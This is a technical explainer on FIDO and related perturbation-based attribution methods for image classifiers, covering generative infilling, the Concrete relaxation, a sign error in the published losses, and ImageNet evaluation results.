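# Explaining predictions with generative models: FIDO and related methods for uncertain and out-of-distribution inputs

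## Why hiding part of an input can mislead an explanation

FIDO ("Fill-In the DropOut") is a method for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. Chang, Creager and colleagues proposed it in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) to fix a problem with older methods, which hide part of an image and measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. Most of those methods replaced the hidden part with flat grey, blur or noise. The resulting image is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the prediction may change more because of the odd replacement than because the original content is missing. FIDO instead fills the hidden part with realistic content from a generative model, a program that has learned to produce new data resembling its training data. Other researchers have since applied the idea to tables of data and to other ways of scoring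 an input.

### Scoring an image by covering parts of it

A classifier takes an input, such as the grid of pixel values in an image, and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, and nobody can tell from their millions of parameters why a given photograph was classified as "pomeranian" with probability 0.9. An attribution map, also called a saliency map when the input is an image, partly explains a prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Perturbation-based attribution computes each score by altering or hiding a part of the input, running the classifier again, and taking the difference between the two outputs.

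Occlusion is the simplest way to explain a prediction by hiding part of the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded an image network's output at each position. The score of a patch is f(x) − f(x′), where f(x) is the probability of the class on the original image and x′ is the same image with the patch greyed out. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel, so inspecting the network's internals alone would have suggested the wrong part.

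These are sensible results, but each drop has two possible causes. The face went away, and a grey square arrived. Occlusion cannot separate them. (With the pomeranian, the new label names something that really is in the picture, which is some reassurance. Often there is none.)

### Grey is not the same as missing

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Nearly every such list, drawn at random, looks like static. Realistic photographs fill only a tiny region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large sample from this region. If training goes well, the outputs are also good on new photographs from the same region, but training doesn't constrain them anywhere else. An image whose left half is a dog and whose right half is flat grey is an out-of-distribution input, one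 unlike those the model was trained on. The network still returns a probability of "dog" for it, as it would for any grid of pixels, but no labelled example determines what that probability should be. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call such outputs extrapolation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods.

The fill can also add evidence. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green patch, which suggests grass and so raises the probability of animals that often stand on it, such as giraffes. The fill can fail to remove evidence too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that grey and black occur in real scenes, on the wall of a house or the body of a car. If a region already has the colour of the fill, hiding it changes nothing, so it scores zero however heavily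 the classifier depends on it.

Masking also causes this problem in audio and time series, not just photographs. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) argues that masking audio always replaces one signal with another, so the output reflects the classifier's joint response to the remaining signal and the replacement. In its experiments, 41–77% of the movement in the outputs under partial masks was in directions that a single attribution score does not capture. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls the shift off the data manifold a critical vulnerability. It measures this shift by estimating the probability density of the original data and checking how likely the altered series are under that density.

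A grey-patch score can still be useful. It measures how the network responds to grey squares, which someone whose camera has dead pixels may well want to know. But people who ask why a photograph got its label are usually asking about something else.

### The prediction with a region unseen

What they usually mean is closer to this: what would the classifier predict if a region were unknown? Probability theory has a definition for that. Call the image x, the region r, the pixels inside it x_r, and all the other pixels x_∖r. For a class c,

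$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \sum_{x_r} p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)$$

The prediction with region r unseen is the average of the predictions over everything r might have contained, weighted by how plausible each possibility is given the rest of the image. This averaging is called marginalisation. It follows from the law of total probability, because the possible contents of r are mutually exclusive and together cover every case. A patch of pixels has too many possible contents to sum over, so in practice one draws a few plausible fills, runs the classifier on each, and takes the mean.

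In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a probability of 0.90 for "dog", and r is a patch of lawn beside the dog. Greying out the patch lowers the probability to 0.30, so the patch's importance appears to be 0.60. Replacing the patch with each of three plausible fills (more grass, grass with some leaves on it, and the edge of a path) gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.80, which average 0.84. The patch's importance is now 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. The other 0.54 was an effect of the grey.

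The average is convenient, but it also has a theoretical justification. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proved in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that, for a fixed data distribution, it is the only way to extend a classifier to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability. The same analysis shows that a grey fill is also consistent with a distribution, but one in which every pixel is always grey. Consistency with a distribution doesn't make the predictions accurate, and averaging over good fills doesn't fix a bad classifier.

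Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) that a region now scores high only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. If one of the dog's eyes is covered, any competent fill will put an eye back, so the probability hardly changes, even if the classifier relies heavily on eyes. The lawn's low score of 0.06 therefore shows that the patch's actual contents added little to what the rest of the image already provided, but not that the network ignores those pixels.

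### Where plausible fills come from

Using the identity requires samples from p(x_r | x_∖r). This distribution is unknown for photographs, but a generative model can approximate it. Three kinds of generative model are relevant here.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network compresses each training image into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. Drawing a code from that distribution and decoding it produces a new image, which tends to be blurry.

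A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. GAN images are usually sharp, but a generator may produce only part of the variety in its training data.

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to real images in increasing amounts. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. This takes many passes through the network per image, and the resulting images are typically realistic and varied.

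By default, these generative models produce whole images from scratch. Filling a hole requires conditional sampling, which means drawing the unknown part from its distribution given the known part. For images this is called inpainting, and a model trained to do it is an inpainter. In slides on FIDO, Chang and colleagues say the method needs only a classifier and an automatic source of plausible alternatives. The second takes more computation. Mucsányi and colleagues consider inpainting the most promising way to define a missing feature, but they warn that it is harder than it sounds and that the diffusion models good at it are huge.

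### Unrealistic probes and unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution inputs come into explanation in two easily confused ways. In one, the explanation method itself creates them. A classifier's output on an ordinary photograph of a dog, similar to thousands in its training set, is as trustworthy as any of its outputs. But when the explanation method covers half the photograph with grey, the result is an unrealistic image, and the classifier's output on it can be less reliable. Filling the covered region with more realistic content directly reduces this problem.

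An input can also be unusual before any part of it is hidden, such as a scan from a machine that contributed nothing to the training set, or a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. The classifier may be confidently wrong about the scan (Mucsányi and colleagues list confidence on novel data among the common failings of machine learning models). It may be justifiably uncertain about the digit, and a user then wants to know which strokes cause the uncertainty. Realistic fills do not answer that question, and they may not even be available, since an inpainter trained on ordinary images has to complete surroundings that are as far from its training data as from the classifier's.

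FIDO deals with unrealistic probes, but it assumes that the prediction is worth explaining and that the inpainter can handle the image. CLUE, a later method, addresses inputs that leave the model unsure by searching for a small, realistic change that would make the model more certain.

### From grey squares to FIDO

Covert and colleagues identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and sorted them by how they remove a feature, which model output they analyze, and how they turn the results into an explanation. The few methods that lead up to FIDO differ mostly in what they put in place of the hidden region and how they choose which region to hide.

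Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that an image contains twice. With two dogs in the picture, covering either one may change nothing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hid random groups of patches instead. Their method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and for an image it runs like this:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.
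2. Make many altered copies, each keeping a random subset of the superpixels and greying out the rest.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which superpixels are present, with at most K non-zero weights.
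6. Read the weights as the explanation. A large positive weight marks a superpixel that counted towards the class.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, which is a large part of its appeal. But nearly every copy in step 2 looks unrealistic because parts of it are greyed out, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the unrealistic copies, so its explanations look innocent.

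Zintgraf and colleagues changed how the hidden region is filled. Their prediction difference analysis builds on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who defined the average over unseen values but, to keep it computable, treated each feature as independent of the others, a very crude assumption for neighbouring pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues slid a 10-by-10 window over the image, sampled its contents from a normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding 14-by-14 patch, and averaged the classifier's output over ten samples. Their score is the fall in log-odds, log₂[p/(1−p)]. For the invented lawn patch, it is 0.78 with the plausible fills and 4.39 with grey. On real photographs, conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more closely on the object than sampling that ignored the surroundings. Generative infilling, in a modest form, is therefore older than FIDO, but this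 procedure took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network, and scored only one window at a time.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, changed how the region gets chosen. They let gradient descent find the mask, a map m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 hides it. Their "deletion game" looks for the mask that minimises

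$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here Φ(x; m) is the image with the masked part replaced, f_c is the classifier's score for class c, and the first term adds a penalty of λ for every pixel hidden. Minimizing this deletion objective finds a small region whose removal lowers the score. The preservation objective, which Fong and Vedaldi call the "preservation game", instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest is hidden. They wanted the replacements to be plausible, but had no access to the process that generates images, so they used a constant colour, noise or blur.

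A bad fill does more harm when the mask is found by gradient descent. Occlusion triggers a network's strange responses only by chance, whereas gradient descent moves towards anything that changes the score, including those responses. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole visible and put sharp artefacts into the sky. Both masks ruined the prediction without showing how the network recognises cups or poles. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask at random by a few pixels, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and learned a coarse mask that they then enlarged. All three measures restrict the shape of the mask but do not change the fill.

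Dabkowski and Gal worked in parallel and aimed for speed. They trained a second network to output a mask in a single pass, at more than a hundred images per second, with an objective that combines preservation and deletion. To keep that network from adapting to one kind of fill, they chose at random during training between heavy blur and a random colour with added noise, using each half the time. They acknowledged that every fill introduces some new evidence and that blur barely changes scenes made of large smooth areas, such as seashores and mountains.

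By the end of 2017, two of the three groups had methods that searched for which pixels to hide, but only Zintgraf and colleagues, whose method did not search, replaced the hidden pixels with plausible content. FIDO learns which pixels to hide and uses a strong inpainter to fill them in.

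## Running FIDO step by step

FIDO takes an image, a classifier and a class (usually the one the classifier predicted) and returns a grid of probabilities, one for each small cell of the image. It draws random masks, fills the holes with an inpainter, runs the classifier on the filled images, and shifts the probabilities towards the masks that scored well. It does this 300 times per image. FIDO doesn't change the classifier, but the classifier must be differentiable, meaning one can compute how its output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

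### Scoring one mask

A mask z holds a 1 for every pixel that stays and a 0 for every pixel that goes. From the mask and the image x, Chang and colleagues build a test image with an infilling function:

$$\phi(x,z) = z \odot x + (1-z) \odot \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{x} \sim p_G(\hat{x} \mid \text{visible pixels of } x)$$

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and p_G is the inpainter's distribution over fills. The test image has the original pixel where z is 1 and a generated one where z is 0. The hidden region can be in many separate pieces, which the inpainter fills together.

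In this formula, the visible pixels go directly to the classifier, and the inpainter uses only those pixels to fill in the hidden ones. Hiding one more patch can therefore change the fill elsewhere in the image.

FIDO then scores the test image by the log-odds of the class:

$$s(c \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.50 gives log-odds of 0, 0.90 gives 2.20, 0.99 gives 4.60 and 0.999 gives 6.91. The last two probabilities differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, so the score still changes with the evidence when the classifier is almost certain.

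Averaging log-odds departs slightly from the definition of a prediction with a region unseen, which averages probabilities. If two fills give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50, the mean probability is 0.70, but the mean log-odds is 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

### The two objectives

A mask that keeps the whole image will usually score well, and so will a mask that keeps only the dog. FIDO needs a reason to prefer the second, so it charges a fixed price λ per pixel. The preservation objective charges for pixels that stay, and the deletion objective charges for pixels that go:

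$$L_{\text{preserve}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-s(c \mid \phi(x,z)) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

$$L_{\text{delete}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,s(c \mid \phi(x,z)) + \lambda \lVert 1-z \rVert_1\right]$$

FIDO minimises one of these two objectives. Here ‖z‖₁ is the number of ones in the mask, 𝔼 is an average over random masks and fills, and θ is the set of probabilities that control the masks.

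In an invented preservation example, the mask has 56 by 56 cells, or 3,136 in total, with a penalty of 0.001 for each kept cell. The classifier gives the full image a probability of 0.95. Keeping every cell gives a penalty of 3.136 and log-odds of 2.944, so the loss, which is the penalty minus the log-odds, is 0.192. Keeping only the 300 cells that cover the dog and repainting the rest still gives a probability of 0.90. The penalty falls to 0.300 and the log-odds to 2.197, so the loss is −1.897. Lower is better, so the small region is clearly the better mask.

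The outcome depends on how confident the classifier was on the full image. If the full image scored 0.999, keeping everything would give a loss of −3.771, and the 300 cells would have to keep the probability above about 0.983 to give a lower loss. Log-odds have no upper limit, so when the penalty per kept cell is small, keeping hundreds more cells can lower the loss even if it only slightly raises a probability already close to 1.

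The size of the penalty also depends on whether the sum runs over pixels or cells. The published formulas sum over pixels, and a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 of them, sixteen to a cell. With λ at 0.001, the penalty for keeping the whole image is 50.2 summed over pixels but only 3.1 summed over cells. Anyone copying λ between implementations should check which grid it applies to.

### The penalties as printed

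The losses above swap the penalties printed in the paper. Chang and colleagues give λ‖1 − z‖₁ for preservation and λ‖z‖₁ for deletion, although their infilling function keeps the pixels where z is 1 and a footnote says that z = 0 means a pixel has dropped out. The version published at ICLR 2019 has the same formulas.

As printed, the preservation loss penalizes hidden cells. In the example, keeping every cell incurs no penalty and gives a loss of −2.944. Keeping only the 300 cells adds a penalty for the other 2,836 and raises the loss to 0.639. Minimizing the loss would therefore keep the full image, and the map would be solid red. The printed deletion loss has the opposite fault, since it rewards replacing the whole image.

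The likely cause is a change of convention. An earlier draft, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Adaptive Dropout and Generative In-filling* (2018), treats pixels with θ below 0.5 as kept, so θ there is the probability of dropping a pixel. If z = 1 means "dropped", both printed penalties are right and the infilling function needs reversing. The published version counts pixels with θ above 0.5 as salient but still calls θ a set of dropout rates.

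This is easy to get wrong. *Simplified Concrete Dropout* (Korsch, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2023) keeps the printed penalties and reverses the infilling function, which works. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) uses penalties that fit a mask of kept pixels but prints the scores with the wrong signs.

| Printed in | z = 1 means | Preservation loss | Deletion loss | Result |
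|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | keep | −s + λ‖1 − z‖₁ | s + λ‖z‖₁ | penalties swapped |
| Popescu and colleagues | keep | s + λ‖z‖₁ | −s + λ‖1 − z‖₁ | score signs swapped |
| Korsch and colleagues | replace | −s + λ‖1 − z‖₁ | s + λ‖z‖₁ | works |
| Corrected form used here | keep | −s + λ‖z‖₁ | s + λ‖1 − z‖₁ | works |

The working version still has a problem at the step where Korsch and colleagues combine the two maps into one with the formula √(θ_SSR ⊙ (1 − θ_SDR)). Here SSR ("smallest supporting region") is the preservation map and SDR ("smallest deletion region") is the deletion map. The result is meant to be high where a region is worth keeping. This works if θ is the probability of keeping a pixel, but in their infilling function θ is the probability of replacing it, so the formula would pick out the background.

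There is little doubt about what Chang and colleagues meant. The slides *Counterfactual Generation* say that FIDO aims to mask out as much of the image as possible while the class stays the same, and Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, which FIDO builds on, also penalizes hidden pixels. The printed losses could hardly have produced the small, concentrated maps in the paper, so the experiments almost certainly ran with the penalties the right way round. The mistake matters mostly to people writing their own implementation.

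### A weighted coin for every cell

A grid of 3,136 cells has 2³¹³⁶ possible masks, a number with 945 digits, so trying them all is out of the question. FIDO gives each cell u its own probability θ_u of staying and draws every cell independently, like tossing 3,136 differently weighted coins:

$$q_\theta(z) = \prod_u \text{Bern}(z_u \mid \theta_u)$$

Bern stands for the Bernoulli distribution, which describes the flip of a weighted coin. Using such flips to randomly switch off parts of a network is called dropout. FIDO applies dropout to the input pixels and fills in the dropped ones, hence the name.

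The search is now over 3,136 numbers that can change gradually. Since the coins are independent, the preservation loss is a straight-line function of each θ_u as long as the others stay put, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{preserve}}}{\partial \theta_u} = \lambda - \Bigl(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z_u = 1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid z_u = 0]\Bigr)$$

The difference in the large brackets is how much the average log-odds rise when cell u is kept and every other cell is sampled with its own probability. If the rise is more than λ, increasing θ_u lowers the loss, so the probability should go up; if it is less, the probability should go down. The probability for a cell that adds nothing moves towards 0 because the penalty of 0.001 still applies.

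Unlike occlusion, FIDO tests each cell alongside thousands of random combinations of the others, so it can detect evidence that two distant regions provide only together.

### Getting a gradient through a coin toss

One could estimate that slope by running the classifier with each cell on and then off, but this would take 6,272 runs for every draw of the other cells. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from a single forward and backward pass through the network. However, it needs every step from θ to the loss to be smooth, and randomly switching a cell on or off is not. Raising θ_u from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the cell unchanged and occasionally flips it.

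Chang and colleagues borrow a way around this from Gal, Hron and Kendall, who developed it in *Concrete Dropout* (2017) so that networks could tune their own dropout rates. They replace the coin with a very steep but smooth switch, known as the Concrete distribution. For each cell one draws a random number η between 0 and 1 and computes

$$z_u = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{t}\left(\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)\right)$$

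where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^{−a}) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression in the brackets is positive exactly when η is greater than 1 − θ_u, which happens with probability θ_u, so the switch comes down on the correct side as often as the coin would. The temperature t sets how sharp it is. FIDO uses 0.1. With θ_u = 0.5, a draw of η = 0.60 gives z_u = 0.98 and a draw of 0.30 gives 0.0002. Draws near the middle are less decisive: η = 0.52 gives 0.69. At that setting about 11% of cells land between 0.1 and 0.9.

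All the randomness is now in η, which does not depend on θ, so the gradient can pass through to θ. Chang and colleagues call this gradient biased because it is the gradient of a slightly different problem from the one with real coins. A lower temperature would reduce the bias, but it would also make the switch so steep that most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a huge one.

With the fill held fixed, changing z_u moves the test image along x_u − x̂_u, the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. The classifier's part of the gradient is its sensitivity at that pixel multiplied by this difference. If the inpainter reproduces the original exactly, the difference is zero and only the penalty acts on the cell, pushing it towards 0. This happens to the dog's eye, which any competent fill restores. Popescu and colleagues warn that generative fills may therefore reduce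 false alarms but miss evidence.

Each gradient is noisy because it depends on a randomly sampled mask and random fills. FIDO draws a minibatch of masks at each step and averages their gradients. Chang and colleagues got unsatisfactory maps with fewer than four masks per batch, which they attributed to the variance.

Korsch and colleagues traced part of the noise to arithmetic. To keep θ_u between 0 and 1, programs commonly store an unrestricted number ϑ_u and compute θ_u = σ(ϑ_u). The Concrete formula then takes the logarithm of θ_u/(1 − θ_u), which simply gives ϑ_u back after a detour through several exponentials and logarithms. Leaving out the detour gives

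$$z_u = \sigma\left(\frac{\vartheta_u + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}{t}\right)$$

The shorter formula is mathematically the same function, so any improvement must come from smaller numerical errors. In a test with 30 runs of 100 steps each, Korsch and colleagues found that the size of the gradient varied less from run to run with the shorter formula, apart from one outlier. They could then use batches of 8 masks instead of the 32 they say the original work used.

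### The loop beside Fong and Vedaldi's

Chang and colleagues print their pseudocode next to Fong and Vedaldi's, and most of the lines match.

| Step | Fong and Vedaldi | FIDO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | one mask with values between 0 and 1 | one probability between 0 and 1 per cell |
| Get a mask | clip the current mask to the range 0 to 1 | draw a minibatch of masks made of zeros and ones |
| Get a fill | apply a fixed rule such as blur | sample from the inpainter, given the mask and the image |
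| Build the test image | z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x̂ | the same formula |
| Compute the loss | preservation or deletion | the same |
| Update | change the mask itself | change the probabilities, through the Concrete formula |
| Return | the mask | the probabilities |

Both columns end in a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, but the numbers mean different things. In Fong and Vedaldi's mask, 0.4 means that the pixel is a mixture of 40% original and 60% fill. This works well enough with blur, since mixing a sharp photograph with its blurred copy gives a less blurred photograph. In FIDO, 0.4 means that about 40% of the masks keep the original pixel unchanged and the rest replace it completely.

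An inpainter requires each pixel to be marked as either given or missing, but a pixel that is 40% present is neither. If it is marked as given, the inpainter can copy the content that the mask was supposed to suppress. Marking it as missing makes the inpainter generate new content, which the formula then blends with 40% of the original. A blend of two realistic photographs is not itself realistic, which defeats the purpose of using a generative model.

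The obvious fix is to treat cells above some threshold τ as given and the rest as missing. Chang and colleagues tried this by adding the Contextual Attention GAN to Fong and Vedaldi's algorithm, with thresholds from 0 to 1. Some thresholds gave maps that spread over much of the picture, while others left almost nothing. On a measure that rewards small, informative regions, where lower is better, moving τ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the result from 1.43 to 0.54. No threshold came close to the −0.09 that FIDO achieved with the same inpainter. Finding the right threshold is a matter of luck because nothing in the optimisation pushes the mask values away from it. FIDO doesn't need a threshold during the search because it samples each mask value as either 0 or 1.

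Drawing many masks also widens the search. Fong and Vedaldi's algorithm improves a single mask in small steps, so it can get stuck on the first decent one it reaches. FIDO starts with random masks that each leave about half the cells visible, and a single batch includes very different ones.

### Settings

Every θ_u starts at 0.5. Chang and colleagues found that this speeds up convergence and avoids trivial solutions, where the mask keeps all of the image or none of it. They use Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.05 that falls linearly over 300 batches. The penalty weight λ is 0.001 in the main experiments. Lower values gave more artefacts with every method they compared, and Fong and Vedaldi's algorithm needed a λ about five times higher to give maps of similar size.

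Two further settings keep the maps smooth. The first is a coarse grid of 56 by 56 values, which FIDO learns and then enlarges to 224 by 224 by interpolation. Chang and colleagues tried several grid sizes and found that a mean-colour fill needs a coarser grid than the GAN does to suppress artefacts. The GAN still left some specks outside the object, and they chose 56 as a compromise between more detail and fewer artefacts.

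The second is a total variation penalty with a weight of 0.01, which Korsch and colleagues write out as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring cells:

$$TV = \sum_{i,j} (z_{i,j} - z_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (z_{i,j} - z_{i+1,j})^2$$

Chang and colleagues apply the penalty to the probabilities θ. In the invented example, if the 300 cells form a 15 by 20 block of 1s surrounded by 0s, neighbours differ in 70 places, which adds 0.70 to the loss. The block's loss is still lower than the loss from keeping everything, at −1.197 against 0.192. If the same 300 cells were scattered singly, each would differ from four neighbours, and the penalty would be 12. Adversarial patterns tend to look like scattered specks, so the penalty removes many of them. It also removes real evidence that is small and scattered. Chang and colleagues found that a strong penalty loses signal, and their earlier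 draft left it out for that reason.

FIDO took about a minute per image on a single 2018 graphics card, much faster than Zintgraf and colleagues' procedure but far slower than Dabkowski and Gal's single-pass network. Each map uses 300 batches of 32 masks, which requires 9,600 fills and 9,600 classifier runs. On a newer card, an RTX 3090, Korsch and colleagues report 40 seconds for 100 steps with batches of 32, and 11 seconds with batches of 8. Those times are for blur fills, so they don't include running an inpainter.

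### The six fills

The algorithm works with any source of x̂, and Chang and colleagues ran it with six. Three are heuristic fills, which ignore the mask:

- Mean uses the average colour of the training images.
- Blur uses a copy of the image smoothed with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 10.
- Random uses random colours with a little Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2).

The other three depend on which pixels are visible, and Chang and colleagues group them as generative:

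- Local gives each missing pixel the average of the visible pixels in a 15-by-15 window around it.
- VAE is an image-completion network, which they describe as a variational autoencoder.
- CA is the Contextual Attention GAN of Yu and colleagues, in its publicly released, pre-trained form. FIDO with this fill is FIDO-CA.

Local is only loosely generative, since it averages neighbouring pixels and has no model of what photographs look like. It is a useful intermediate case because it uses the surroundings without any information about what dogs look like. The VAE also departs slightly from the theory, because Chang and colleagues used its average prediction, which gave better results than random samples. This gives one smooth fill per mask and leaves out the range of plausible contents that marginalisation is meant to cover.

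Korsch and colleagues went back to blur for practical reasons. Their classifiers tell bird species apart by details such as a red wing patch, and blur removes such details while leaving the rest of the scene recognisable. A GAN would also have needed training on related images. However, they wrongly list blur among the content-aware fills that Chang and colleagues found superior. It was one of the three heuristics that produced more artefacts.

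Chang and colleagues ran nearly all of their experiments with the preservation objective. The deletion objective produced more artefacts, especially with the mean-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is too easy to satisfy because the classifier has 1,000 classes, and anything that raises the probability of one of the other 999 lowers that of the class in question, whereas raising the probability of a particular class requires something specific to it.

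### Reading the finished map

In a preservation map, a value near 1 means that by the end of the run FIDO kept the cell in nearly every mask, because the cell raised the class score by more than the penalty for keeping it. A value near 0 means that the inpainter could replace the cell without lowering the score much. Chang and colleagues show values near 1 in red and values near 0 in blue. Popescu and colleagues subtract 0.5, so values above the starting point are positive and values below it are negative. If θ is the probability of keeping a cell, a deletion map has to be flipped to 1 − θ before it is compared with a preservation map.

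The red region can include parts of the image outside the object. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO-CA marked part of the net around the fish. Chang and colleagues interpret the net as context that the classifier uses. This is quite possible. If tench in the training photographs often appear with nets, a net is good evidence for "tench", and an explanation of the classifier should include it even though a person asked to outline the fish would not. But the net may instead matter because of its effect on the inpainter. The inpainter works from the visible pixels, so a strip of net may lead it to generate surroundings that suit a fish, and the classifier may be responding to those. One could distinguish these explanations by replacing only the net, keeping the rest of the test image fixed, and checking whether the probability of "tench" drops.

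Chang and colleagues did something similar with a photograph of a goose. The classifier gave the original a probability of 1.000, and it still gave 0.999 when everything outside the region that FIDO-CA kept was repainted. The researchers then hid parts of that region by hand. The probability fell to 0.945 without the head and to 0.347 without the body. Hiding parts this way measures how much each one affects the probability, which the values in the map do not measure.

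Apart from the smoothing penalty, the loss is linear in each θ_u, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1, however shallow the slope. A cell that adds 0.01 to the log-odds and a cell that adds 1.0 both exceed the 0.001 threshold, so both move towards 1. Adam makes the two look even more alike, because it rescales the gradients so that small and large ones produce steps of similar size. A θ_u of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a cell is 90% likely to be important, or that it is three times as important as a cell at 0.3.

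The final value reflects how steadily the gradient pushed in one direction, and for how long. Suppose the program stores ϑ_u, as Korsch and colleagues describe, and the learning rate falls from 0.05 to zero. A cell with a perfectly steady upward push moves by about 0.05 per step at first and less later, roughly 7.5 in total over 300 steps, and ends with a probability of 0.999. With a schedule of 100 steps, the same cell would end at about 0.92, even with the same image and classifier. A value near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the pushes may have cancelled out or the run may have been too short.

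Independent coins also cannot represent the fact that either of two regions would be enough. Suppose a picture has two dogs, and the log-odds are 2 if at least one dog is visible and −2 if neither is. If each dog is kept with probability 0.5, both disappear in a quarter of the masks, and the average score is 1. Always keeping one dog and always replacing the other gives 2, and it incurs a smaller penalty than keeping both. FIDO will tend to settle there, with one dog red and the other blue, although the classifier treats them alike. Which dog turns red depends on the random draws early in the run. Chang and colleagues repeated their runs with four random seeds and got similar maps on the images they show, so such ties may not be common. Rerunning FIDO with another seed is a simple way to find one.

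## What the tests of FIDO found

No one knows exactly which pixels a neural network relies on, so researchers can't check an attribution map against a correct answer. They use indirect scores instead. Chang and colleagues computed theirs with a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. FIDO-CA did better than every other explanation method on one of the two main scores and worse than all of them on the other.

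### Two scores from one rectangle

Both scores start from the smallest rectangle that contains every part of the map with a value above 0.5.

The localisation error is the share of images for which this rectangle misses the object. The rectangle counts as a hit if its overlap with a human-drawn box is more than half of the area the two cover together.

The saliency metric leaves the human-drawn boxes out. Dabkowski and Gal, who introduced it, crop the photograph to the rectangle, stretch the crop to full size, run the classifier on it and compute

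$$\log \max(a,\, 0.05) - \log p$$

Here a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class on the crop. Lower scores are better. A crop with 20% of the image and a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. Cropping avoids the artefacts that a mask's edges can create, and the floor of 0.05 on a stops tiny rectangles from producing extreme values. But p has no floor, so an image with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, and a few such failures can raise the average a lot.

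These results cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a network's late layers and their gradients. The real-time method is Dabkowski and Gal's single-pass network.

| Map or box | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Central box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Human-drawn boxes | 0.0% | 0.392 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
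| Real-time method | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| FIDO, mean fill | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO-CA | 57.0% | −0.021 |

All three generative fills score better than all three heuristic fills on the saliency metric, and FIDO-CA also scores better than the human-drawn boxes. On localisation, however, FIDO-CA does worse than simply placing a box in the middle of every photograph.

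Chang and colleagues reply that human-drawn boxes are the wrong target, because people draw them around whole objects, while FIDO-CA keeps only what the classifier needs. Suppose a dog's box covers 60% of the photograph and the classifier needs only the head, which fits in a rectangle covering 20%. Under the overlap rule, even that perfect rectangle scores 0.33 and counts as a miss. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) similarly object that a localisation score penalises a map for including the road under a car, even when the classifier relies partly on the road to recognise the car.

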